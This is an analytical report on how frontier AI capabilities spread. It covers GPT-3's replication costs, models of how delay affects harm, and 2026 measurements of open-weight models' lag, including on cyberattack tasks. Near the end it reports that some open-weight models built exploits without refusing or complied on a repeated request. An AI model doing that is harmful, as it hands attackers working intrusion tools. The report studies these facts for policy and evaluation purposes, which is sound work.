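# Does delaying the spread of a frontier AI model change its long-run effect on society?

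## The question and how a delay could reduce harm

GPT-3 is a language model, a computer program that continues text a user gives it. OpenAI, the American company that built it, described it in a paper in May 2020 but kept the model on machines it controlled. Outsiders had to ask for access, and OpenAI could refuse them or cut them off. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Meta released OPT-175B, a model about as good as GPT-3, to approved researchers two years later, in May 2022, and BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download, followed.

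Would GPT-3 and its equivalents have done more harm if those two years had been three months, and less if they had been five years, or would the same harm have happened at a different time? The question also applies to other models, because often one developer builds a model with a new capability and others obtain something equivalent later and more cheaply. A developer or a government can sometimes lengthen that interval, but a longer interval may or may not do any lasting good.

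Opinions differ on how much a delay matters. Shevlane's thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper partly with artificial general intelligence in mind (AI with the wide-ranging mental abilities of a human). The employee added, "But it's months, it doesn't really count." By contrast, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the success of protective measures depends on how much time passes between a large developer discovering a harmful capability and malicious or irresponsible people gaining access to it.

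### Models, weights and access

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. To find good values for the weights, a computer runs the model on a huge body of text, compares its guess at each next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. This training takes an enormous amount of computing power for a leading model. Running the finished model takes far less, and anyone who has a copy of the weights does not have to pay for training. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) infer in *Frontier AI Regulation* that many more people can afford to misuse such a model than could afford to create one.

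Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights, and users send text over the internet and get text back. According to Shevlane, this lets the developer monitor inputs and outputs, vet companies that want to build products on the model, and shut out people who break the rules. OpenAI (2020) gave this control as one of its reasons for offering GPT-3 only in hosted form, since a developer cannot adjust access to an openly released model when harmful uses turn up. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Pilz and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible because the developer gives up all control over the copies.

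Proliferation, or spread, means that a capability reaches people whom its first developer cannot monitor or cut off. This can happen even if the original weights never leave the developer's control, because another group can train a new model that matches the original's design and performance, which is called replication. Rethink Priorities defines replication strictly, requiring the same architecture and scores within 2% of the original on the same tests. Someone who wants to do harm doesn't need such a close match and can use a substitute, meaning any other model good enough for the task, however they obtained it.

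A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of any model at the time. Anderljung and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for highly capable models that could endanger public safety. Newer models can surpass a frontier model within a year or two, but it can still be as dangerous as on the day it appeared.

### Natural lag and added delay

The natural lag is the time others would need to obtain a substitute for the model even if nobody tried to slow them, since they have to find computing power and skilled staff. Shevlane argues that GPT-3's scale held up independent replication for a while. Added delay is the time that a decision, such as withholding weights or a paper, adds to the natural lag.

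The length of a restriction is a poor guide to the delay it adds. Suppose rivals need two years to match a model after reading the paper about it, and the developer withholds the paper for six months. If no rival has the same idea in the meantime, they match the model after two and a half years instead of two. If a rival is already working on the idea, it has less need of the paper, and six months of secrecy may add only a few weeks. Leaks can also shorten the delay. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier suspects that news of unpublished models sometimes passes between peers at different laboratories.

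How much delay a developer's choice causes also depends on what it would have done instead. If OpenAI had posted GPT-3's weights in May 2020, anyone with suitable hardware could have had the model at once, so compared with that, keeping the weights private accounts for nearly all of the two years. But if OpenAI would otherwise have kept the weights private and published its paper sooner, its actual choice added at most the few months for which it held the paper back.

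Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She doubts that anyone can keep a dangerous capability scarce for good. Once one developer reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it drops quickly, so the authorities would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. A delay can still have a lasting benefit, but only if people use the time to prepare, for instance by helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security or by stockpiling protective equipment before an outbreak.

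### A small model of the harm

A simple mathematical illustration makes the point more exact. The illustration is this report's own, and its numbers are not estimates for any real harm.

Let $h$ be the harm per year that a capability would cause after it has spread, if nobody had built defences against it. Harm usually shrinks with time, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes society as typically adapting to the risks that new technologies bring. Let $k$ be the rate at which defence work reduces the harm, so that after $t$ years of work the yearly harm has fallen to $he^{-kt}$. With $k = 0.5$, each year of work cuts the yearly harm by 39%; with $k = 2$, by 86%. Only defences in use where the harm would occur count towards $k$. For example, a software patch protects a hospital only once the hospital has installed it.

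Now suppose that defence work starts on the day of the first demonstration and that spread comes $T$ years later. There is no harm until $T$, and from then on the harm each year is whatever the defences built so far still let through. Adding it all up gives

$$\int_T^{\infty} he^{-kt}\,dt = \frac{h}{k}e^{-kT}.$$

An added delay of $D$ years changes $T$ to $T + D$, which multiplies the total by $e^{-kD}$. Six months of added delay therefore cuts the total by 22% if $k = 0.5$, and by 63% if $k = 2$. Security researchers use a similar delay when they keep a newly found flaw secret until the affected companies have had time to release a fix, and Anderljung and colleagues compare this practice to holding back dangerous models.

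A delay removes the harm that would have fallen between $T$ and $T + D$. After that, each year brings as much harm as it would have without the delay, because the defenders have been working the whole time. A large percentage reduction can therefore be a small amount. Suppose $h$ is 100 units a year and the natural lag is two years. With $k = 0.5$, a six-month delay reduces total harm from 74 units to 57. With $k = 2$, it reduces the total from 0.9 to 0.3, because fast defenders have nearly finished by the end of the natural lag and there is little harm left to prevent.

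If defence work instead starts only when the capability spreads, the total harm is $h/k$, which does not depend on $T$. A delay still prevents harm while it lasts, but society is no better prepared when the capability spreads than it would have been at the earlier date. Each later year is therefore worse than it would have been without the delay, and the extra harm exactly equals the harm the delay prevented. The OpenAI employee's remark fits this case well, though here a five-year delay would reduce total harm as little as a five-month one.

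Defences may also never come, so that $k = 0$. The capability then does $h$ of harm every year for as long as it remains in use and dangerous, and a delay of $D$ years prevents $D$ years of that harm. If twenty years of harm would have followed, a six-month delay removes 2.5% of it. That could be a great deal of harm, but the yearly rate is still $h$ once the harm begins.

The opening question about three months, two years and five years now has an answer for each set of assumptions, again with $h$ at 100 units a year:

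| Assumption | Spread after 3 months | Spread after 2 years | Spread after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts at demonstration, k = 0.5 | 176 | 74 | 16 |
| Work starts at demonstration, k = 2 | 30 | 0.9 | under 0.01 |
| Work starts at spread, k = 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Work starts at spread, k = 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| No defence (k = 0), total for the 20 years after demonstration | 1,975 | 1,800 | 1,500 |

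Most real cases will fall between these rows. If defence work starts $s$ years after the demonstration and before the spread, the total is $(h/k)e^{-k(T-s)}$, so starting a year sooner reduces it as much as adding a year of delay. Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer change $T$ and $s$. Pushing back the date of wide availability increases $T$. Forecasting the capability more clearly reduces $s$ by letting defence work begin earlier, if possible before anyone has demonstrated the capability. If officials and companies wait for the first attacks before they act, a longer delay doesn't reduce the total, because $s$ increases along with $T$ and $T-s$ stays the same.

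A restriction can also slow defenders. Grover is a model that generates fake news articles, built to study defences against them. Its lead author told Shevlane in an interview that the biggest danger lay in *not* releasing such models, because researchers who could not study them would have no answer when adversaries built better ones. Withholding a model may therefore lower $k$ while the restriction lasts, and even a small drop can cancel the benefit of a longer delay. Defenders who work at a rate of 0.4 for two and a half years end up exactly as well prepared as defenders who work at 0.5 for two years, so the extra six months make no difference. One remedy is a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders may use a model before the public can.

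The model simplifies in three ways. It uses a single date of spread, but a sophisticated adversary (an attacker, such as a state agency, with the means to find a substitute when access is restricted) may have the capability long before an opportunistic misuser (someone who does harm only when a capable tool is cheap and easy to get). It also holds $h$ fixed, but Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would sharply increase harm without a new release. Finally, it assumes that somebody notices the capability in time. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users keep finding abilities in a model that its developers had missed. If the first demonstration comes after the weights are public, there is no buffer for a delay to lengthen.

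Two further omissions affect the case for delay in opposite ways. Some harm is irreversible, so even a temporary delay may have permanent effects. But a delay also postpones benefits. Anderljung and colleagues credit open models with cheaper access to advanced AI and with academic research that would otherwise be impractical.

To judge a particular delay, we need to know how much time it adds, given what others could have built or downloaded anyway. We also need to know how fast people can turn that time into deployed protection, which may take weeks for one kind of harm and many years for another. Finally, we need to know what prompts people to start that work. If they start only when the model spreads, the length of the delay doesn't affect the total harm.

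## How GPT-3 was copied and why copying gets cheaper

In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Ben Cottier reconstructed how others caught up with GPT-3. The study took about 500 hours and drew on exchanges with around 30 experts. Most of its figures are estimates with 90% intervals, ranges he thought 90% likely to contain the true value. Where he had no better method, he chose a range he would have been willing to bet on.

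### Who matched GPT-3, and when

Cottier calls a model GPT-3-like if it learned by predicting text, uses its whole network for every prediction, and took at least $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. The threshold is an imperfect measure of ability, since a developer can use that much computation and still produce a poor model, so he also compared test scores where developers had published them. By September 2022 he had found thirteen models that met the definition. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3 and two that did not meet it: PanGu-alpha, from a Chinese group that included Huawei, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from EleutherAI, an independent research collective that had set out to replicate GPT-3.

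DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was the first to train a stronger model than GPT-3. It finished training the model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but published nothing about it for a year. Anyone judging by public announcements in the summer of 2021 would therefore have wrongly thought that OpenAI was still ahead, more than a year after its paper.

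Outsiders waited much longer for an equivalent they could run themselves. OPT-175B came out 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get Meta's approval to download it. He counted it as a replication because it averaged about 2% worse than GPT-3 on the 14 tests run on both models, which just met his definition. In January 2023, however, he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly weaker than GPT-3 overall. If so, OPT-175B was only a rough substitute, and it took more than 23 months for a model with downloadable weights to match GPT-3.

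Meta spent far less than OpenAI had:

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12M (5M–33M) | $1.7M (1.5M–2.3M) |
| All computing, with experiments and failed runs | $49M (15M–130M) | $6M (4M–10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips explain most of the sevenfold fall in the first row. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100 chip. Meta used its successor, the A100, which cost about the same to rent and can be up to six times as efficient. Meta also seems to have kept its chips busier. It reported running them at 47% of their theoretical top speed, against 21% for GPT-3, though developers may measure this differently.

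Meta could have done better still with a training recipe that DeepMind researchers published in March 2022, too late for OPT-175B. They had fitted a formula for a language model's prediction error $L$, given its number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) $D$ in its training text:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which works out to $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. DeepMind's formula for a model's error, given its size and training data, puts GPT-3's at about 2.00. Cottier calculated that the same error could be reached with as few as $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ operations, by training a model of 15 billion parameters on 1.17 trillion tokens. OpenAI had made GPT-3 too big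 and trained it on too little text. Once DeepMind had published the formula, anyone who could collect enough text could train a GPT-3 equivalent with a third of the computation. The smaller model would also be cheaper to run.

### What slowed the copiers and what helped them

Cottier concludes that access to computing power was the main obstacle. He estimates that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries in an average GPT-3-like project (interval 3 to 81). For GPT-3 itself, he estimates that computing cost 31 times as much as gathering the raw text (interval 7 to 97).

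The next requirement was expertise, and Cottier judged that a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. Money can make up for some lack of skill by covering beginners' extra practice runs and idle chips. With about $2 million for computing ($0.5–5 million), only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. With about $10 million ($3–30 million), four people with two years of full-time experience between them could have done it. A leading contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that EleutherAI had the skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this overconfident, because the group had never got far enough to face the problems of a full-sized run.

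He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model up to then had come from an AI company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included one. Intelligence agencies may have built others in secret, but he knew of none and did not estimate how likely that was.

Google and DeepMind already had enough chips and engineers. Cottier thinks they were not convinced that a much larger language model would be so useful until they saw OpenAI's results. DeepMind had been watching the effects of scale more closely than Google, which took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. OpenAI's two restrictions therefore slowed different groups. Keeping the weights private slowed EleutherAI and university researchers, who could not afford to train their own model, but it did little to slow DeepMind, which could train a better one as soon as it had reason to.

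Cottier ranks publicity first among the things that sped up copying. OpenAI had tried to avoid it by writing the GPT-3 paper so as not to attract attention and skipping the blog post that usually accompanied a major result. For about seven weeks, few people searched for GPT-3 on Google. Then, in July 2020, people with early access to the hosted model began posting demonstrations on Twitter, including some of GPT-3 writing working software, and searches peaked within about two weeks. Hosted access had kept the weights private but let the public see what the model could do. Cottier is very uncertain, though, whether the excitement changed any plans at the leading laboratories.

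Donated computing came second. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware, let EleutherAI train GPT-NeoX-20B on it for free. French state research agencies gave about €3 million of computing to BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM. At best, these donations brought recipients to OpenAI's 2020 level, so they widened access to an old capability without threatening anyone's lead.

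Free software for training large models came third. NVIDIA had released Megatron-LM, a program that splits the training of one model across thousands of chips, and the teams behind OPT-175B, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B all built on it. Cottier estimates that the lack of ready-made code delayed EleutherAI, a small group, by two months (one to six months) but delayed Meta, with its larger staff, by only two weeks (one to six weeks).

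Each copier's by-products also helped the next one. EleutherAI had to assemble its own training text, which Cottier thinks delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about four weeks (range one to ten). It published that text, and Meta then trained OPT-175B partly on it. OpenAI's paper listed its training settings, and EleutherAI adopted them instead of running its own experiments. Publishing all such settings saves a copier about 8% of its computing costs (range 1% to 20%). Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade. A developer who wants to slow it has to withhold details such as training settings as well as the weights, but has no control over what other groups publish.

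### How much delay the secrecy added

Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper appeared. He allows three months for testing the model and writing it up, which leaves about four months of avoidable delay. DeepMind published its Gopher paper twelve months after training, which leaves nine months of avoidable delay after the same three-month allowance. He thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

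He did estimate what would have happened if OpenAI had never published the GPT-3 paper or its earlier paper on how performance grows with scale. Another group would then have taken about six months to find the same thing unaided, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He started by asking when experts would have expected a model of GPT-3's size, and combined three answers. The average growth of training runs pointed to 25 months after the real date. The same trend, adjusted for the fact that record-setting models usually run well ahead of the average, pointed to 2 months. A researcher's offhand remark pointed to 12. He gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, which yields 11 months:

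$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11.$$

He then cut the figure to six. A former Google engineer had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but no surprise, and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018 in ways the trend did not fully capture. The weights and the final cut are personal judgements.

If six months is about right, keeping both papers secret permanently would have delayed the strongest laboratories by only half a year. That delay might not have helped defence at all. When a developer withholds only a model's weights, people still know about the capability and can start preparing for it. Withholding the paper hides the capability from them too, so defence work is delayed by as much as the spread, unless the developer tells defenders privately.

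Cottier warns that he often generalises from a few models of one kind, that many of his figures could be several times too high or too low, and that his main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on evidence. The dates and order of events are much more certain than his claims about what would otherwise have happened. GPT-3 may also have been unusually slow to spread. Small groups matched the best image generators much sooner, which Cottier attributes largely to cost. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, took about a sixth as much computation to train as GPT-3, on chips up to six times as efficient, which could make its training about 36 times cheaper.

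### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Pilz and colleagues describe the general pattern with a small model. A developer spends $i$ dollars on training. The money buys $f_h(i)$ operations, where $f_h$ depends on the hardware on sale, and the operations produce a model with performance

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)),$$

where $f_a$ depends on the training methods known at the time. As hardware and methods improve, both functions rise.

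The spending needed to reach a fixed level of performance therefore falls every year, and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two trends roughly account for the drop. Chips for machine learning doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year, and better methods halved the computation needed for this task every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together they cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold yearly drop that takes $1,000 to $5 in four years.

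The same improvements let a developer build a better model each year for a fixed amount of spending. This is the performance effect, and it helps the richest developers as much as anyone. Suppose a large laboratory is the first to build a model with some new capability. A medium-sized company can afford the same capability a few years later, and an individual some years after that, but by then the laboratory has built a stronger model. The leaders also raise their spending (spending across AI companies grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021), so their lead can widen while old capabilities spread.

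A leader's growing advantage is therefore weak evidence of how long a particular capability will stay scarce, although the leader's better model may help with defence. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and spending more no longer gives anyone a meaningful lead. If a harmful task has such a ceiling, followers eventually match the leader at it.

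The model assumes that everyone gains equally from new methods, which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but released almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods reach others when employees change jobs, someone leaks them, or another group has the same idea.

### How long until a small budget is enough

A short formula turns these trends into a waiting time. Suppose that reaching a fixed capability costs $C$ today and that the cost falls by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years it is $C/g^t$. A group with a budget of $B$ can afford the capability once $C/g^t = B$, and solving for $t$ gives

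$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}.$$

If $C$ is the $12 million cost of GPT-3's final training run and $B$ is the $100,000 a small company might spend, the cost must fall 120-fold. The table shows how long that takes if only methods improve, and if chips also keep doubling in performance per dollar every two years.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Better methods only | Better methods and cheaper chips |
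|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 6x | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 16x | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60x | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |

The lowest and highest rates come from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which gives the range of existing estimates as 3x to 60x a year. The 16x row is a point between them, included to show how the wait shortens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of roughly 2x to 6x, based on a 2024 study.

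Researchers' estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study measured how well language models predict text. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), it found that the computation needed for a given result halved every eight months, or fell 2.83-fold a year. But people who misuse a model want it to complete tasks, and that ability may improve at a different rate.

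Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. A single test is a poor guide over several years, since early models all fail it and later ones all pass. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, on the assumption that model $m$ scores

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

on test $b$. Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to all the scores puts every model on one scale, which makes it possible to ask how much less computation later models needed to reach the same point. The rates they found were higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with it. Their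 scale reduces ability to a single number, so it could miss a model that is ordinary in general and unusually good at one dangerous task.

How much computation a new method saves also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two changes account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older network design to the transformer, which GPT-3 uses, and DeepMind's better balance between model size and training text. Both save more in large runs than in small ones. Leading developers increased their computation about fourfold a year, so part of what looks like steady invention may come from applying the same few ideas at a larger scale. A group with $100,000 works at a small scale and may gain less from new methods than the headline rates of progress imply.

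The result also depends on which models a researcher compares. The first model to reach a new level is often wasteful, as GPT-3 was, so comparing it with the most efficient later model gives a steeper fall than comparing typical models from each year. A later model may also have learned from the outputs of a stronger one, in which case its own training run would look very efficient because someone else had paid for much of the work.

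GPT-3's history gives a rate near the bottom of the range. The cost of copying it fell sevenfold in 23 months, or 2.8x a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. Combining the extremes of Cottier's intervals gives annual rates from 1.5x to 5x. But Meta copied GPT-3's design, including its wasteful ratio of model size to training data. Someone who only wanted a substitute could have used DeepMind's recipe from the spring of 2022, which needed a third of the computation, and the cost would have fallen about twentyfold.

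The formula leaves out the shortage of skilled people and the cost of learning how to do the job. Including OpenAI's experiments and failed runs raises $C$ to $49 million, which adds 1.3 years to the wait if costs fall 3x a year and four months if they fall 60x a year. A richer group waits less. Without those added costs, a group with $1 million to spend would wait 2.3 years for GPT-3 at 3x and about seven months at 60x.

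A developer or government can lengthen the wait only by slowing the fall in cost. If secrecy about methods reduced the yearly fall in cost for outsiders from 6x to 3x, the $100,000 group would wait 1.7 years longer, considerably more than OpenAI gained by holding its paper for four months. One developer cannot achieve this alone, since the improvements come from many laboratories and from chip makers. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, expects that they would have to restrict some research to slow progress for more than a few months. He also acknowledges that this would be hard to enforce, because researchers can move abroad and states can hide their own programmes. A more efficient method also cannot be made secret again once it is public.

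### Ways around the training bill

The formula gives the wait for a group that trains its own model from scratch. There are quicker ways to get the capability.

One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The copier sends a large number of questions to a hosted model, saves the answers, and trains a cheaper model to answer similarly. A stronger model's answers can teach more than the same amount of ordinary web text, because they show directly how to do the task. The copier doesn't need the original weights, but does need a reasonable model to start from, and the new model mainly picks up the skills that the questions cover. The developer can look for suspicious bulk use and close accounts, but every paying customer receives outputs that could serve as training material. Hosting a model therefore protects much less against distillation than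 against someone running the original model without supervision.

A model can also be stolen. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Barnett puts the largest open models at around a terabyte, so either would fit on an ordinary portable drive. He notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Pilz and colleagues expect that competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal the weights of highly capable models. In 2022 Cottier knew of no case of anyone stealing a GPT-3-like model, and neither of the two security specialists he asked could name a real theft of any AI model. This is weak evidence that no thefts had happened, since the victim of a perfect theft would never notice it. Cottier expected the temptation to grow as models became more valuable and developers published less. How long a thief must wait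 depends only on how well the developer guards its computers, not on $C$ or $g$.

The third option is to wait until a developer that can afford the training gives the weights away. BigScience did this with BLOOM in 2022. Cottier estimates that a capable computer science graduate could then set the model up on rented computers and generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240. OpenAI's restriction on access to GPT-3 had encouraged such releases. Meta's researchers complained in their OPT-175B paper that limited access was holding back work on the faults of large language models, and BigScience said it had released BLOOM so that more than a few industrial laboratories could fully use such systems.

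If the price of a training run had kept falling by 2.8x a year, as it did between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, it would not have reached $100,000 until about the start of 2025. People without millions of dollars had rough equivalents of GPT-3 more than two years earlier because Meta and BigScience had the computing power to train them and wanted others to have them.

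## How far cheaper models trail the frontier, and what restriction adds

The public waited more than 23 months for a downloadable model as good as GPT-3. In 2026 the wait for an equivalent of a leading model was usually a few months. Researchers estimate the wait by taking the test score of a downloadable (open-weight) model, finding the first closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that scored as high, and counting the time between the two releases.

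### The gap on general tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one scale of general capability, as Ho and colleagues did. Its page *Open-weight models*, which lists its studies of the subject, puts the average gap between these models and the frontier at about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. On the capability scale, the gap was about 7 points in the earlier study and 8 in the later one.

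An extra month is small compared with the error in these measurements. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, at 151.6 points, with an error range from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 three months before that. If Kimi K2.6's true score were two points lower, its gap would be more than eight months instead of five. Closed models improve in jumps, so a small error in a score can change the measured gap by about three months.

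*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), gives the newest measurement. It compared models on 3 December 2026 using an index suited to comparisons over several years. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

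Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in the summer of 2026, and Ergo 175 days in December 2026.

These numbers don't forecast when open-weight models will match today's best closed model. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, and nobody knows how long open-weight developers will need to close the remaining 31-point gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a similar comparison from June, also warns that "months behind" describes the level an open-weight model has already reached, and that the closed frontier may be much further ahead in ability.

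### The gap on hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill directly. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which researchers gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. The models also attacked simulated computer networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

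GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. On the simulated network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall on a network after losing track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill.

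Other testers compared GLM-5.2 with different closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
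| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

The measured gap for the same model is thus twice as large on one test as on another. AISI's finding that the gap narrowed is more reliable than a comparison between organisations would be, because AISI chose the 70 tasks to compare new models with old ones. But the finding rests on only two open-weight models from 2026.

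By October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. That estimate used an Epoch AI scale for hacking, which draws on about fifteen tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. The gap may have widened after July, or Epoch's tests may be harder for open-weight models than AISI's are.

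There is reason to expect the gap to widen somewhat. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month figure did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports an early test, which the two governments' institutes ran together in July. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also gave it 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code, and it never managed to take control of the program. The best closed models did so in 20 cases on average.

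### What a gap in months leaves out

Open-weight models may be further behind on real work than on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests and private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Part of that difference may be spurious, because private testers often rent open-weight models from outside companies that may run them badly.

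CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and still found something similar. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test, in which models had to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai may have tuned its model to the public problems, deliberately or not. The private test may also be harder, which could widen the gap between the models.

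A model's lag in days is also a poor guide to its usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were both three to four months behind the frontier when they came out. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that companies pay Anthropic for. The risk of misuse likewise depends on whether an open-weight model is capable enough for a particular crime, which it can be even when it is seven months behind the frontier.

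The recommended setup for Kimi K3 is 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Few individuals own close to that many, but others can rent them or pay a company that hosts the model, which may or may not check what its customers do. People who will only use a home computer have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

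Running costs are low enough that they stop almost nobody. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, costs $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best model at hacking.

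Kimi K3 did succeed sometimes. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.7$, two runs give a 91% chance of at least one success. With $p = 0.1$, an attacker needs 22 runs for a 90% chance, which would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price, so a persistent attacker could make up for a weaker model with a modest sum of money. But the estimate of $p = 0.1$ is very loose, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. In addition, 21 failed attacks might alert a real company's staff, while the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with a foothold inside the network. A real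 attacker would have to gain that foothold first, which takes skill that the test doesn't measure.

Safeguards, however, make the practical gap smaller than the tests suggest. The two governments' testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 never refused a request to build an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a program), and DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused but complied when AISI asked again. An open-weight model may already be the best hacking assistant available to a small-time criminal.

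### How much of the gap comes from restriction

The whole gap exists because developers keep weights private instead of posting them on launch day, much as it did with GPT-3. It is harder to say how much companies' and governments' efforts to slow followers add to the gap. The two main methods are limiting Chinese developers' access to chips and trying to stop them from training on American models' answers (distillation).

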